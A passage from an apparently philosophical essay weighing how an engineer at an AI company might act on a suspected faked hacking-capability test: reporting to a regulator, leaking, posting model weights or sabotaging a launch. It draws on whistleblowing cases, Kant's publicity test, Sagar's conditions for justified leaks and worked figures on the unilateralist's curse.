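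Removing Ashine's name later would not have helped him, because the police had already read it. A correction would not have helped either, because the information that got him into trouble was true. The 2010 release shows that editing could probably have protected him, but also that it takes time, and nobody can properly edit 200,000 documents in a few weeks.

One confirmed case doesn't show how many there were. The CPJ works to protect journalists, so it would be less likely to hear about a farmer who had talked to American soldiers, and police in a repressive country don't usually announce how they found someone. An AI company's test logs contain few names of secret informants, so leaking them would probably be less dangerous to the people named. Leaking a customer database or users' private conversations with a chatbot could be as dangerous as leaking the cables.

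### Causing harm and enabling it

The Ethiopian police, not Manning or WikiLeaks, threatened Ashine. A leaker may think this clears her of blame, since other people decided for themselves what to do with the files.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it is no worse, and almost all their opponents think it is. A leaker doesn't fit neatly into either category, because she hasn't attacked anyone but has done more than stand by. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, note that moral philosophers have normally treated doing and allowing as if they covered every case, while psychologists have studied enabling separately.

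Philosophers who discuss enabling usually mean removing an obstacle, such as unlocking a neighbour's door while a burglar waits outside. Some think this is morally like letting the burglary happen, and others think it is often as bad as doing the harm oneself. Posting a model's weights seems worse than removing an obstacle, because the leaker also supplies the tool. The burglar or hacker deserves most of the blame in either case, but that doesn't reduce the blame deserved by the person who helped.

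In Ashine's case, the Committee to Protect Journalists held the Ethiopian government responsible for its own "abhorrent behavior", but also said that WikiLeaks had "ultimate responsibility" for any harm from the information it held. WikiLeaks answered that it had no influence over what happened in Ethiopia, and that the cable hadn't described Ashine as an American informant. The second point is true but didn't help Ashine, because the police wanted to know who his source was.

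WikiLeaks also said that full publication had become inevitable. A journalist had published a password that unlocked the whole collection, and people online had found out (Taylor, 2011, *Journalist flees Ethiopia after being named in WikiLeaks files*). If the files were bound to spread, publishing them made less difference. But WikiLeaks could still have left the names out of the copy on its own website.

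Manning was less directly involved in the harm, since she had given WikiLeaks the cables more than a year earlier and didn't choose to publish the names. But because she had handed over more than she could read, the safety of everyone named in the cables depended on how careful each later holder was, and one of them accidentally revealed the password. A leaker can foresee that accidents become more likely as more people hold a file, even if she can't predict the particular accident.

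Having only enabled a harm is therefore a partial excuse at best. It is a fairly good excuse if the misuse was hard to predict or if anyone could have got the same means elsewhere, but a poor one if the misuse is the obvious result. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of openly released image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The developers published those models deliberately, so this isn't evidence about leaks, but anyone who posts a powerful model today can foresee that some people will misuse it.

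The engineer has a particular reason to reject the excuse that other people did the harm. She objects to the launch because the model would help other people break into computer networks, though the company wouldn't break into any itself. If that excuses her for posting the weights, it also excuses the company for selling the model. She also can't claim credit for a report that leads a regulator to stop the launch while denying any responsibility for an attack that her leak made possible, because both outcomes depend on what somebody else decides to do.

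### When the report is wrong

A confidential report is usually the easiest act to undo, but it can still do serious harm to the person it accuses. An anonymous letter began an affair at the French carmaker Renault, which in January 2011 dismissed three managers on suspicion of selling secrets about its electric cars. Renault's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, defended the dismissals on television. Investigators then found no trace of the foreign bank accounts where the three had supposedly hidden the payments. In March Renault apologised to them and promised compensation, and suspicion fell on a member of its security staff.

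The apology corrected the false belief, and money could make up for lost pay, but neither could undo the harm of the two months in which much of France had thought the managers were spies. Renault did most of this damage by acting on the accusation and defending it in public before anyone had tested it. Someone who makes a report can't fully control what the recipient does with it, which is a good reason to choose a recipient who investigates before acting.

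The wording of the report matters too. If the engineer writes that her colleague falsified a test when he had only corrected an error, she has accused an innocent man of fraud. The regulator needs the files more than it needs her theory about him, so she can write instead that there are two versions of the result and that she can't find a reason for the change. That will still be true when he explains it.

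Mistaken reports can also hurt people who never hear of them. If a regulator delays a safe model for a month, users lose a month of its benefits, and some of them may be defending networks against the same attacks that worried the whistleblower. Officials who spend that month on a false alarm also have less time for the next report, which may be true. These harms are usually small for each person, and they are a reason to check the obvious explanations before reporting, but seldom a reason to say nothing about a failed safety test.

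### The four acts compared

The table covers a situation in which the engineer is wrong about the test. Each entry describes the typical case, and a careful or careless version of the same act could have quite different effects.

| Act | Restoring the earlier state | Correcting a false belief | Compensating the injured | Third parties most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a regulator | Mostly possible, apart from any delay and some lost trust | Usually easy, because few people heard the accusation | Often possible if a colleague loses pay or a job | The accused colleague, and users waiting for the launch |
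| Memo leaked to the press | Impossible once many people have read it | Partly possible, but no help where the harm comes from true details | Possible for the few people whose losses somebody can trace | People named in the memo, and colleagues |
| Weights posted online | Impossible once other people have copies | No help, because the model works whatever people believe | Rarely possible, because victims are hard to trace and may be numerous | Possible victims of misuse anywhere |
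| Launch system disrupted | Often possible with good backups, but much harder if the damage stays hidden | Possible once someone admits or discovers the sabotage | Often possible for lost money and work, but harder for someone who urgently needed the service | Colleagues, users, and people who rely on connected services |

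## Publicity and accountability: who can check the person acting

The harm a mistake does also depends on how soon somebody notices it. The engineer may be slow to notice her own mistake because she already suspects that a colleague faked the test. Other people can correct her only if they know what she is doing, and stop her only if they have some power over what happens next.

### Three kinds of openness

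An act can be open in three ways. People may know that someone has done it, why she did it, and who she is, and they may know some of these things without the others. During the Watergate scandal, readers of the *Washington Post* could see that someone was leaking and could judge what he revealed. But as Delmas notes, the FBI agent known as Deep Throat kept his name secret for more than 30 years.

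An anonymous report can be open in the same two ways. Suppose the engineer sends a regulator both versions of the test result with an unsigned letter explaining why they worry her. The regulator knows that somebody has made a report and on what grounds, but doesn't know her name. The company may not know about the report yet, but the regulator is the one who has to judge the evidence.

Covert sabotage hides the act, the reasons for it and the person responsible. If an engineer secretly sabotages a launch system, colleagues who see it fail don't know that anyone has acted, so they can't ask who did it or why. An unsigned note would reveal the act and the reasons, but only after the damage was done.

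The acts also differ in whether a person can still carry them out after announcing them. If the engineer tells her manager on Monday that she will go to the regulator on Tuesday, he may put pressure on her, but she can still go. A strike usually works better when the employer knows about it beforehand. If she announces that she will sabotage the launch system, the company will stop her by revoking her access.

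### Kant's publicity test

Kant proposed a moral test based on publicity in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if I have to hide my principle for it to work, it is because everyone would resist the injustice it threatens to do to them all.

Kant's test can show that an act is wrong but not that it is right, because a sufficiently powerful person has no need to hide anything. A company that announced it would launch its models regardless of their test results might pass Kant's test.

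The test also seems to condemn some justified secrets. Police can't tell a suspect that they are tapping his phone. Sagar argues in *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015) that citizens let their representatives keep secrets because publicly debating the details of a surveillance programme would defeat its purpose. People who hid fugitives from slavery also had to keep the hiding places secret.

A defender of Kant can reply that the test applies to the principle and not to each act. A legislature can openly pass a law that lets police tap phones with a warrant, even though every tap is secret. This reply supports the police but gives little support to the saboteur. Her principle would be something like "an employee may secretly break the company's systems whenever she is convinced that a launch is dangerous". If employees announced that they followed this principle, the company would restrict their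 access, and colleagues with nothing to hide would object to working with people who might be deceiving them. By contrast, legislators already publish the principle that an employee may report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator without telling her manager.

Leaking is harder to judge by Kant's test. The signatories of the 2024 open letter publicly defended releasing confidential information about risks when other processes had failed, and Achiam predicted that product teams would respond by shutting safety staff out of meetings. On Kant's reasoning, that resistance counts against the signatories' principle. But people also resist principles for bad reasons. Slaveholders would have fought any public promise to shelter fugitives, but their resistance would not have shown that sheltering them was wrong. We therefore have to ask who would object and whether they would be right to, and Kant's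 test gives little help with that. The engineer can still take a useful warning from it, since her innocent colleagues would object to her sabotage as strongly as whoever changed the figure.

### Three questions about accountability

Openness alone doesn't make a person accountable, so to judge whether she is, we can ask who can examine her claim, who can reject it before it takes effect, and who can impose consequences on her if she has acted badly.

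| Act | Who can examine the claim? | Who can reject it in time? | Who can impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report to a regulator | The regulator, which can often demand the original files | The regulator | A court, if she knowingly lied, and her employer within legal limits |
| Unsigned report to a regulator | The regulator, though it may be unable to ask her questions | The regulator | Nobody, unless someone identifies her |
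| Leak to a newspaper | The journalist first, and readers later | The journalist, though she can try another | Her employer or a court, if they identify her |
| Files posted online | Anyone, but only afterwards | Nobody | Her employer or a court, if they identify her |
| Covert sabotage | Nobody, because she makes no claim | Nobody | Her employer or a court, if they catch her |

The power to reject a claim in time matters most to the people a mistake would harm. If the regulator finds that the original test was faulty, it can close the case and the launch can go ahead. The company can punish a saboteur months later, but by then she has already stopped the launch because of a mistaken belief.

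Punishment is a weak check on someone who is certain she is right and willing to go to prison. An anonymous reporter may face no punishment, yet other people can check her claim quite well. A regulator can reject a true report, out of laziness or because it doesn't understand the technology. That is a good reason to let the reporter take her evidence to a second official body, but not to let her decide alone.

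### Sagar's problem

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar, the political theorist who doubts that an insider sees enough of the picture, examines how citizens who allow officials to keep secrets can know that the officials aren't abusing that secrecy. Like Bellaby, he doubts that legislators and judges can reliably find out, because they depend on the officials for the information and, he adds, for the expertise to understand it. Sagar argues that an independent panel wouldn't help much, since its decisions would be secret too and citizens would have no better reason to trust it.

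Leaks get around this obstacle, and Sagar thinks they are the main way for citizens to learn about hidden wrongdoing. But nobody elected or appointed the leaker, and nobody checks her decision before she acts on it. She breaks the law on behalf of fellow citizens who never asked her to. In his words, her "warrant is therefore tenuous", so she must act modestly.

Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, quotes the five conditions that Sagar sets. A justified leak:

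1. reveals an abuse of public authority;
2. rests on clear and convincing evidence;
3. does not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety;
4. is as limited in scope and scale as possible;
5. is public, which means that the leaker gives her name.

As Noden (2016) explains in *Politics*, a profile of Sagar, the last condition lets the public examine her motives. Sagar fears that anonymous leaks turn public debate into a battle of leaks and counterleaks in which nobody knows what to believe. If the officials who exposed Valerie Plame had been required to sign their leak, for example, readers would have seen at once that people close to the president were attacking a critic's wife.

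Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks Sagar gives up on official checks too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the US government fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 per cent. This shows that insiders can correct other insiders. But people usually have to know a document exists before they can appeal for its release, so the panel is less useful for programmes the public doesn't know about.

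Sagar's first condition is strict because he takes an abuse of authority to mean a violation of the law. He therefore rejects Snowden's leaks, since all three branches of government had approved the surveillance. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most, if not all, of the five conditions. Scheuerman (2015), in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"*, objects that Snowden's central claim was that the programmes were illegal, and that Sagar comes close to accepting as lawful whatever powerful officials call lawful. The appeals court's ruling against the phone programme supports Scheuerman on that part of the leak.

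The engineer's company has no public authority to abuse, so the first condition would have to be changed to fit her case, perhaps to require that the company is concealing a serious danger from the people exposed to it. She would still have difficulty meeting the condition about evidence, because her files don't show why the figure changed.

### Anonymity and retaliation

A leaker who gives her name is easier to question, but also easier to punish. Kumar and Santoro reply to Sagar that an anonymous disclosure is better than silence when those are someone's only real options, as long as the disclosure serves the public interest and comes with proper evidence. They draw on the philosopher Frederick Elliston, who argued that other people can check an anonymous claim against the same sources the whistleblower used, whatever her motive. Elliston also thought the objection to anonymity weakens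 as unfair retaliation becomes more likely.

Sagar concedes that a rule requiring names would deter even well-meaning officials, and he allows anonymous leaks that reveal gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Delmas defends anonymity more generally, because whistleblowers risk their careers and sometimes long prison sentences, and their families suffer too. Only 13 per cent of the 30 famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported anonymously, but famous cases are probably a poor guide to how many people want to.

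Elliston's argument is strongest when the evidence consists of documents. A regulator that receives the engineer's two files can demand the file history from the company without knowing who sent them. If she reports only a remark she overheard, the regulator has little except her word, so it matters a great deal who she is and whether she has a grudge. This matters to the accused colleague as well, because she may have just lost a promotion to him, and he can't point this out without knowing who accused him.

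She could instead report confidentially, so that the recipient knows her name but keeps it from the company. Or she could stay anonymous and report through a lawyer, as Beri and Baker suggest for a future AI whistleblower office, and the lawyer could pass the regulator's questions back to her. Both routes keep much of the protection of anonymity and let someone test her story. With either one, though, the company may guess who reported the log if only four people could have opened it.

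Fear of retaliation is a much worse excuse for hiding sabotage than for reporting anonymously. An anonymous reporter hides her name but wants the regulator to know everything else. A saboteur would usually have to hide the act even if her employer promised not to punish her, because the company would repair the fault once it knew about it.

### Must she accept punishment?

Some people think anyone who breaks the law for a good cause must accept the penalty. Aftergood describes a 2009 hearing in which an American judge, T. S. Ellis, said he could accept an illegal disclosure if the person was willing to stand up and say, "I did it. Give me the consequences." Snowden did not meet this standard, because he gave his name soon after the first stories but stayed out of reach of the American courts. Aftergood says Snowden's flight was arguably a more profound breach of faith than breaking his secrecy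 agreement.

The idea that lawbreakers should accept the penalty comes from the tradition of civil disobedience. *Is Rand Paul right about Edward Snowden's "civil disobedience"?* (Brenner, 2013) traces it from Socrates through Thoreau and Gandhi to Martin Luther King. Accepting a penalty is supposed to prove that the lawbreaker is sincere and respects the law in general. It may also discourage people from breaking the law casually.

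Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, doubts that these arguments require a trial. He argues that Snowden had already shown his sincerity by giving up a well-paid job and a comfortable life in Hawaii, and that his exile was unlikely to tempt imitators. He also notes that Gandhi accepted prison without respecting British colonial law. His main argument is that accepting punishment shows respect for the law only if the court respects the law too. Snowden faced charges under the Espionage Act, which Scheuerman considers vague and probably unconstitutional, and Manning had recently received a 35-year sentence. Scheuerman still thinks that evading punishment should probably remain the exception.

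Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, agrees with Scheuerman that Snowden was justified but thinks he is wrong to rely on the philosopher John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. Rawls defined it as a public act, done with fair notice and a willingness to accept the legal consequences. Brownlee says Snowden plainly failed both requirements, and that the prospect of an unfair trial doesn't change this. But she considers the requirements unreasonable. The authorities would have stopped Snowden if he had given notice. In her view, it was enough that he explained himself afterwards and accepted the risk of punishment by revealing his name. Accepting a penalty also doesn't prove respect for the law, because a protester may go to jail simply for the publicity.

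Delmas reaches a similar conclusion about leaks. She grants that accepting punishment can show commitment and help the public see an illegal act as a message to them. But a leak already addresses the public, and a leaker can show her commitment by what she gives up. Delmas would like courts to let leakers argue that the public had a right to know. This last point seems the most important in the dispute, because a trial makes someone answer for her reasons only if the court will consider them.

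The philosopher Piero Moraro thinks people who commit civil disobedience have no duty to accept punishment, but do have a duty to face prosecution, because they owe their fellow citizens an answer. Weltman, in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?*, thinks they may skip even the trial if they answer adequately in some other way. That seems right in principle, but answering adequately is difficult outside a court. Someone who gives interviews from abroad can choose her interviewers and ignore questions she dislikes, and nobody can make her produce documents.

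These arguments are about civil disobedience, and whistleblowing may be something else. In *Charting Dissent* (2018), Santoro and Kumar argue that whistleblowing is a form of civil dissent against uncontrolled government secrecy, distinct from both civil disobedience and conscientious objection. A conscientious objector, such as a doctor who refuses to perform abortions, typically asks to be excused from a task and needn't reveal anything, whereas a whistleblower wants other people to learn what she knows. Whistleblowing is closer to civil disobedience. Santoro and Kumar cite Bok, who observed that whistleblowing often breaks no law, and that civil disobedience lacks the disloyalty and accusation in her account of whistleblowing. Bok thought the two could overlap, as when former CIA agents openly broke their oath of secrecy by publishing books about practices they considered unlawful.

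If Santoro and Kumar are right, the duty to accept punishment, which comes from King, doesn't automatically extend to whistleblowers. The engineer's report to a regulator would probably break no law, so she would have no lawful penalty to accept. If the company dismissed her for it, it would be punishing its accuser, and she would have no duty to accept that. An illegal leak is a less clear case. She should be ready to explain herself to someone who can challenge her, but that doesn't oblige her to accept whatever sentence a court might impose.

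An engineer who commits sabotage has more to answer for, because she has damaged other people's work and perhaps let a colleague take the blame. Scheuerman recalls that King contrasted breaking the law openly and lovingly with the conduct of segregationists who burned black churches at night and then did everything they could to avoid prosecution. The engineer's motives are nothing like theirs, but if she keeps quiet, she too is choosing not to answer for the damage. Confessing later would partly remedy this, but nobody would have had the chance to tell her beforehand that she was wrong.

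### Journalists and evaluators as checks

An insider who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator gives someone else the chance to decline to take the matter further. A good journalist can check and edit the files and ask the company for its side. An evaluator may be able to tell whether the original hacking test was faulty, which few journalists could do. A newspaper that publishes a false accusation may also have to defend it in court.

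Journalists are a weaker check because the insider chooses them. Sagar reports that Snowden was "livid" when the *Washington Post* sought legal advice before publishing, and that he then approached Glenn Greenwald, who pressed the *Guardian* to publish without hearing out the government. Delmas views the journalism that followed much more favorably, and cites the *Guardian*'s editor, who praised how carefully several newsrooms edited the material but was not a neutral judge, since his own was one of them. Sagar and Delmas may both be right, because journalists can remove dangerous details carefully and still be too eager to run the story.

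Sagar thinks reporters who publish secrets about surveillance have a duty to approach the government first, because they don't know which other operations depend on the same methods. The engineer could likewise ask a journalist to contact the company before publishing. The company might give the innocent explanation, but the contact would also warn whoever changed the figure, so the journalist should have copies of both files first.

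The recipient of a leak may be no more accountable than the insider who leaked it. Züger (2013), in *Re-thinking civil disobedience*, criticises WikiLeaks for its internal secrecy and its reliance on Assange as a single decision-maker. An insider who gives files to such an organisation adds a second person's judgment to their own, but outsiders can't see how that person reached it.

Many evaluators need the company's cooperation to do their work, and those that depend on the company for access or income may accept its explanation too readily. There is also a risk that evaluators who already want AI development to stop will be too quick to believe the engineer.

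The engineer can make the check stronger by choosing a recipient who might well disagree with her. She should give that person the evidence against her suspicion as well as the evidence for it, and mention anyone who has already looked at the files and disagreed. If she keeps approaching journalists until one agrees with her, that agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

### When the employer answers to nobody

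It may seem unfair that the engineer has to show her evidence and find a sceptical recipient while executives can launch a dangerous model without consulting any of the people it might harm. If nobody can hold the company to account, she might ask why she should have to answer to anyone. Scheuerman makes a similar complaint about Sagar, who doubts that Congress and the courts can control officials but still expects leakers to defer to what those officials call lawful. At OpenAI, employees who warned executives about poor monitoring reportedly had no success.

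Companies answer to courts, customers and shareholders, but often only after the harm. The complaint that they answer to nobody is therefore at least partly right, and it gives the worker a good reason to go outside the company early and to withhold her name from an employer that could punish her unfairly. But it doesn't excuse her from every check. The people whose networks are at risk can't question her or the executives, so they need somebody who can examine both sides.

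A report to a capable regulator provides accountability, so the less accountable the company is, the stronger the case for reporting. If no regulator can or will act, the same reasoning supports a limited leak to a newspaper or an evaluator, because the public can then demand an explanation from the company. It doesn't support posting the model's weights, because giving strangers a hacking tool wouldn't make the executives explain their conduct.

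The complaint helps the saboteur least, because the executives would still not know why the launch failed and nobody outside the company would have any new reason to question them.

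## The unilateralist's curse and the caution each act calls for

Suppose twenty employees could each break the launch system. All of them want what is best for the public, and breaking it would do more harm than good. Nineteen see this and leave the system alone, but the twentieth wrongly thinks breaking it would do more good than harm, and breaks it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. But bidders want the item for themselves, while the people in a unilateralist's curse share a goal and disagree only about how to achieve it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 because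 he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

In the model, an act has a true value V, which is positive if the act would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. N people can each carry it out alone. None of them knows V, so each makes an estimate that equals V plus an error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

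Suppose the act is harmful, and let p be the chance that any one person mistakenly thinks it is good. The chance that she gets it right is 1 − p, and the chance that all N people get it right is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. One person will then wrongly judge the act beneficial 15.9 per cent of the time.

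| People able to act alone | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

A group of twenty is more likely than a person acting alone to include somebody who is badly wrong, even though each member is at least as careful.

The curse is weaker when the harm is obvious. If V were −3 and the typical error were still 1, the chance that at least one of twenty people would act would fall to 2.7 per cent. But people may also make larger errors when the stakes are higher. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that there is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on their theories and reach very different conclusions. If the harm and the typical error are both three times as large, the chance is 96.8 per cent again, and the mistake does three times as much harm.

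N is also smaller than the number of employees, because it counts only those who could carry out the act and know enough to consider it. If the engineer is the only person who has opened the log, N may be one, and she can learn nothing from her colleagues' silence.

Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse is milder when people can undo the act. Even then, a mistake wastes resources, some of the harm may happen before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. Still, the milder curse gives the engineer a second reason to prefer reversible acts, besides keeping her options open.

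### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people in such situations should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the effect of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The first, collective deliberation, is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. The engineer could ask the others with access to the log what they make of it. This won't always work, because people may still disagree after a long discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute. It is also nearly useless to a saboteur, because asking her team whether to break the launch system would warn them.

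The second way, which the paper calls meta-rationality, is for each person to allow for the curse in her own judgment. Before acting, she asks what she should believe if she turned out to be the only one willing to act. The others' decision not to act would then be evidence that she has overestimated the value of acting. But their silence is good evidence only if they considered the matter and decided against acting. The engineer's colleagues may have said nothing because they were afraid or never opened the file.

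Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be, assuming that the true values of possible acts vary around zero about as much as people's errors do. If only one person could act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the act's value is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. On the same assumptions, a person whose estimate is 0.54 should be about 65 per cent sure, on her own evidence, that the act would do good, and one whose estimate is 1 should be about 76 per cent sure. Extending the calculation to twenty people gives a threshold of about 1.84, or 90 per cent.

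This extra caution sacrifices little benefit when several people could act. With four people and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step (V = −1) falls from 49.9 per cent to 8.8 per cent. The chance that somebody takes an equally beneficial step falls only from almost 100 per cent to about 94 per cent.

The third way is moral deference, in which people keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because tall people are no more likely than anyone else to overrate the act. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference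 at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

It is hard to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only people able to carry out the act can vote, the result may leave out those who chose not to acquire that ability because they thought the act was wrong. At an AI company, the bias could run in the other direction. People who think its models are too dangerous may refuse to work there, or leave as Coxon did, so the remaining staff could underrate the danger when they vote. The people whose networks the model might help to attack have no vote, although they have the most to lose.

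### Whether people already allow for the curse

People in the basic model naively act on their own impressions, without considering what other people's inaction means. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that fully rational people who share the same goal would not do this. Each would reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction suggests the act is bad. But if everyone therefore stayed silent whatever their impressions, their silence would carry no information, and each could trust her own impression again. The solution is for people with a favourable impression to act only some of the time.

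In one of the essay's examples, fifteen people each form an impression of whether an act would be good, and each impression has a three in four chance of being right. The essay's formula implies that someone with a favourable impression should act about 15 per cent of the time. If the act is harmful, the chance that at least one of them does it is then about 43 per cent, compared with nearly 99 per cent if everyone with a favourable impression acted. Rational people can therefore still do quite badly, because they can't see each other's evidence. If the fifteen took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

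Real people seem to be somewhere in between. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were economic games for members of the public. In others, AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges made decisions in imagined scenarios. Participants acted alone too often, even when others might know more than they did. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking a step that looked worthwhile. This dislike reduced the excess of unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

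An insider with evidence of danger at an AI company is often in that position, so she may need less warning against rashness than the basic model suggests. The experiments can't settle this, because choosing in a scenario is very different from risking a job or a prison sentence.

### Passing the decision on

A whistleblower who reports to a capable regulator usually doesn't decide the outcome. If she is wrong, someone else still has to agree with her before the company must halt its launch. Armstrong describes a similar case in medicine, where a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs.

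In an invented example, twenty employees can each refer a matter to five independent assessors, who decide by majority whether to take some drastic step, such as halting a launch. The step would be harmful (V = −1), and the assessors are no better at judging it than the employees, so each assessor wrongly approves it 15.9 per cent of the time. A majority wrongly approves it only 3.1 per cent of the time. At least one employee refers the matter in 96.8 per cent of cases, so the step is taken in about 3.0 per cent of cases. If any employee could take the step alone, it would be taken in 96.8 per cent.

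The assessors also approve most good steps. If V is +1, at least one of the twenty is almost certain to refer the matter, and the majority approves the step 96.9 per cent of the time. The results get worse if the assessors have the faults below.

| Who decides | Harmful step happens | Good step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee alone | 96.8% | Nearly 100% |
| Five independent assessors | 3.0% | 96.9% |
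| Five assessors, two of whom always approve | 39.2% | 99.6% |
| Five assessors, two of whom always refuse | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| Five assessors who simply adopt the reporter's view half the time | 49.9% | 98.4% |
| Five assessors who ignore half the matters referred to them | 1.5% | 48.4% |

If the company chooses and pays the assessors, the more likely problem is that some of them will always refuse. With two such assessors on the panel, about four good reports in ten fail, and with three, every report fails. An employee who knows this has good reason to report to someone else.

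If assessors see only the evidence a whistleblower chose to send, they may adopt her view, which largely defeats the purpose of asking them. The engineer should therefore tell the regulator where to find the original test files and who might explain the change, as well as why she is suspicious.

Ignoring reports at random reduces the number of harmful steps, but it blocks good steps just as often. A company that did this might see few false alarms and conclude that its system was working. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an approach that puts internal reporting first because it can correct misunderstandings without the harm of public disclosure. Under this approach, it is reasonable to go outside when the internal process doesn't respond. The curse supports this exception, since reporting is safer only because someone reviews the report.

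Going outside differs from asking again until someone agrees. If each of the twenty employees could demand a fresh panel, the chance of the harmful step would rise from 3.0 per cent to about 9.4 per cent. Appeals are still worth having, but a second panel should know why the first refused.

### The cost of false alarms

In the example, somebody refers the harmful step to the assessors 96.8 per cent of the time. Nearly every case in which nothing should happen therefore produces a false alarm, which can cause delay and unfair suspicion.

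Suppose each review does one twentieth as much harm as the harmful step would. The expected harm from false alarms is then about 0.048, and the few harmful steps that get through add about 0.030. The total, 0.078, is much less than the 0.968 expected when any employee can act alone. More than half of it comes from the reviews, so making them quicker and more discreet may be the easiest improvement.

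The same figures show how sure an employee needs to be before she reports. If a good step does as much good as a harmful step does harm, reporting is worthwhile if she thinks the step has at least an 8 per cent chance of being good. If the review itself also does half as much harm as a harmful step, she needs to be about 53 per cent sure. A confidential request to look at two test files is close to the first case, while a televised raid on the company's offices would be closer to the second.

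Eight per cent is far too little to justify accusing a colleague, but it may be enough for a neutrally worded report, provided the engineer has checked any explanation she easily and safely can.

### Leaks and willing newspapers

An insider who posts files online decides alone to make them public. If she takes them to a newspaper instead, at least one other person must agree to publish them. But Bostrom and colleagues also use the press as an example of the curse, because one willing outlet is enough. After the leaker makes her unilateral decision, the editor most eager to publish makes a second one.

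Suppose the twenty employees can approach five newspapers, each of which judges as well as one of the assessors. A harmful leak now appears in about 56 per cent of cases. The panel of assessors, with the same number of members and the same accuracy, reached a harmful result only 3.0 per cent of the time. The whole difference arises because a leak needs approval from only one newspaper, while the panel needed three of its members to approve.

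If the employees could approach only one newspaper and had to accept its answer, the chance would be about 15 per cent. But only about 84 per cent of good leaks would appear, instead of almost all of them. An insider who has already tried a regulator and found it captured may reasonably think that too many good leaks would be lost. She can still treat a refusal as important evidence if the editor turns the story down because the test looks faulty, rather than because the subject is dull.

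Real newspapers may do better than this example if they investigate before publishing, or worse because they compete for stories and a cautious editor knows a rival may publish first. To leak a limited memo about the failed test, the insider needs much stronger evidence than she would need to make a report, but slightly less confidence than she would need to post the memo online herself.

Leaking to one evaluator who has promised confidentiality is closer to reporting, because the evaluator can reject the engineer's interpretation before anyone else hears it. But a convinced evaluator may have no power to halt a launch and may want to go public. The engineer and the evaluator therefore have reason to agree beforehand on what the evaluator may do with the material.

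### Weights and the missing later check

If the engineer posts the model's weights, nobody else can reject her decision before it takes effect, and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

A release also lets everyone who downloads the model choose how to use it. If 100,000 people download it and one in 10,000 would use it to attack a hospital, somebody will almost certainly try. The arithmetic is much the same as in the unilateralist's curse, though this isn't strictly a case of it, because criminals aren't trying to serve the common good.

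Fewer people can reach the weights than can open a test log, which reduces the curse. If four people can post them, the chance of a mistaken release in the basic model is 49.9 per cent, still very high but much lower than for twenty. A company could reduce it further by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. The chance that at least two of the four make the same mistake is about 12 per cent.

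*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the interests of AI systems, warns that requiring a second person doesn't remove the problem. If any two willing people are enough, the two most optimistic decide. Among twenty people, the chance that at least two are wrong is still 85 per cent. So finding one sympathetic colleague should give an insider little reassurance, especially if she chose him because he was likely to agree.

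The engineer should probably not post the weights even if she is 90 per cent sure that doing so would do good. That level of confidence might be enough if a mistaken release did about as much harm as a good one did good, but a mistaken release could hurt many people for years. Some of her doubt is also about what strangers will do, and she can't reduce it by reading the test log more carefully.

### Sabotage as a spoiler case

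The curse can also stop good projects. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to introduce what can be called a spoiler case, in which any one person can prevent something, so the outcome depends on whoever underrates it most.

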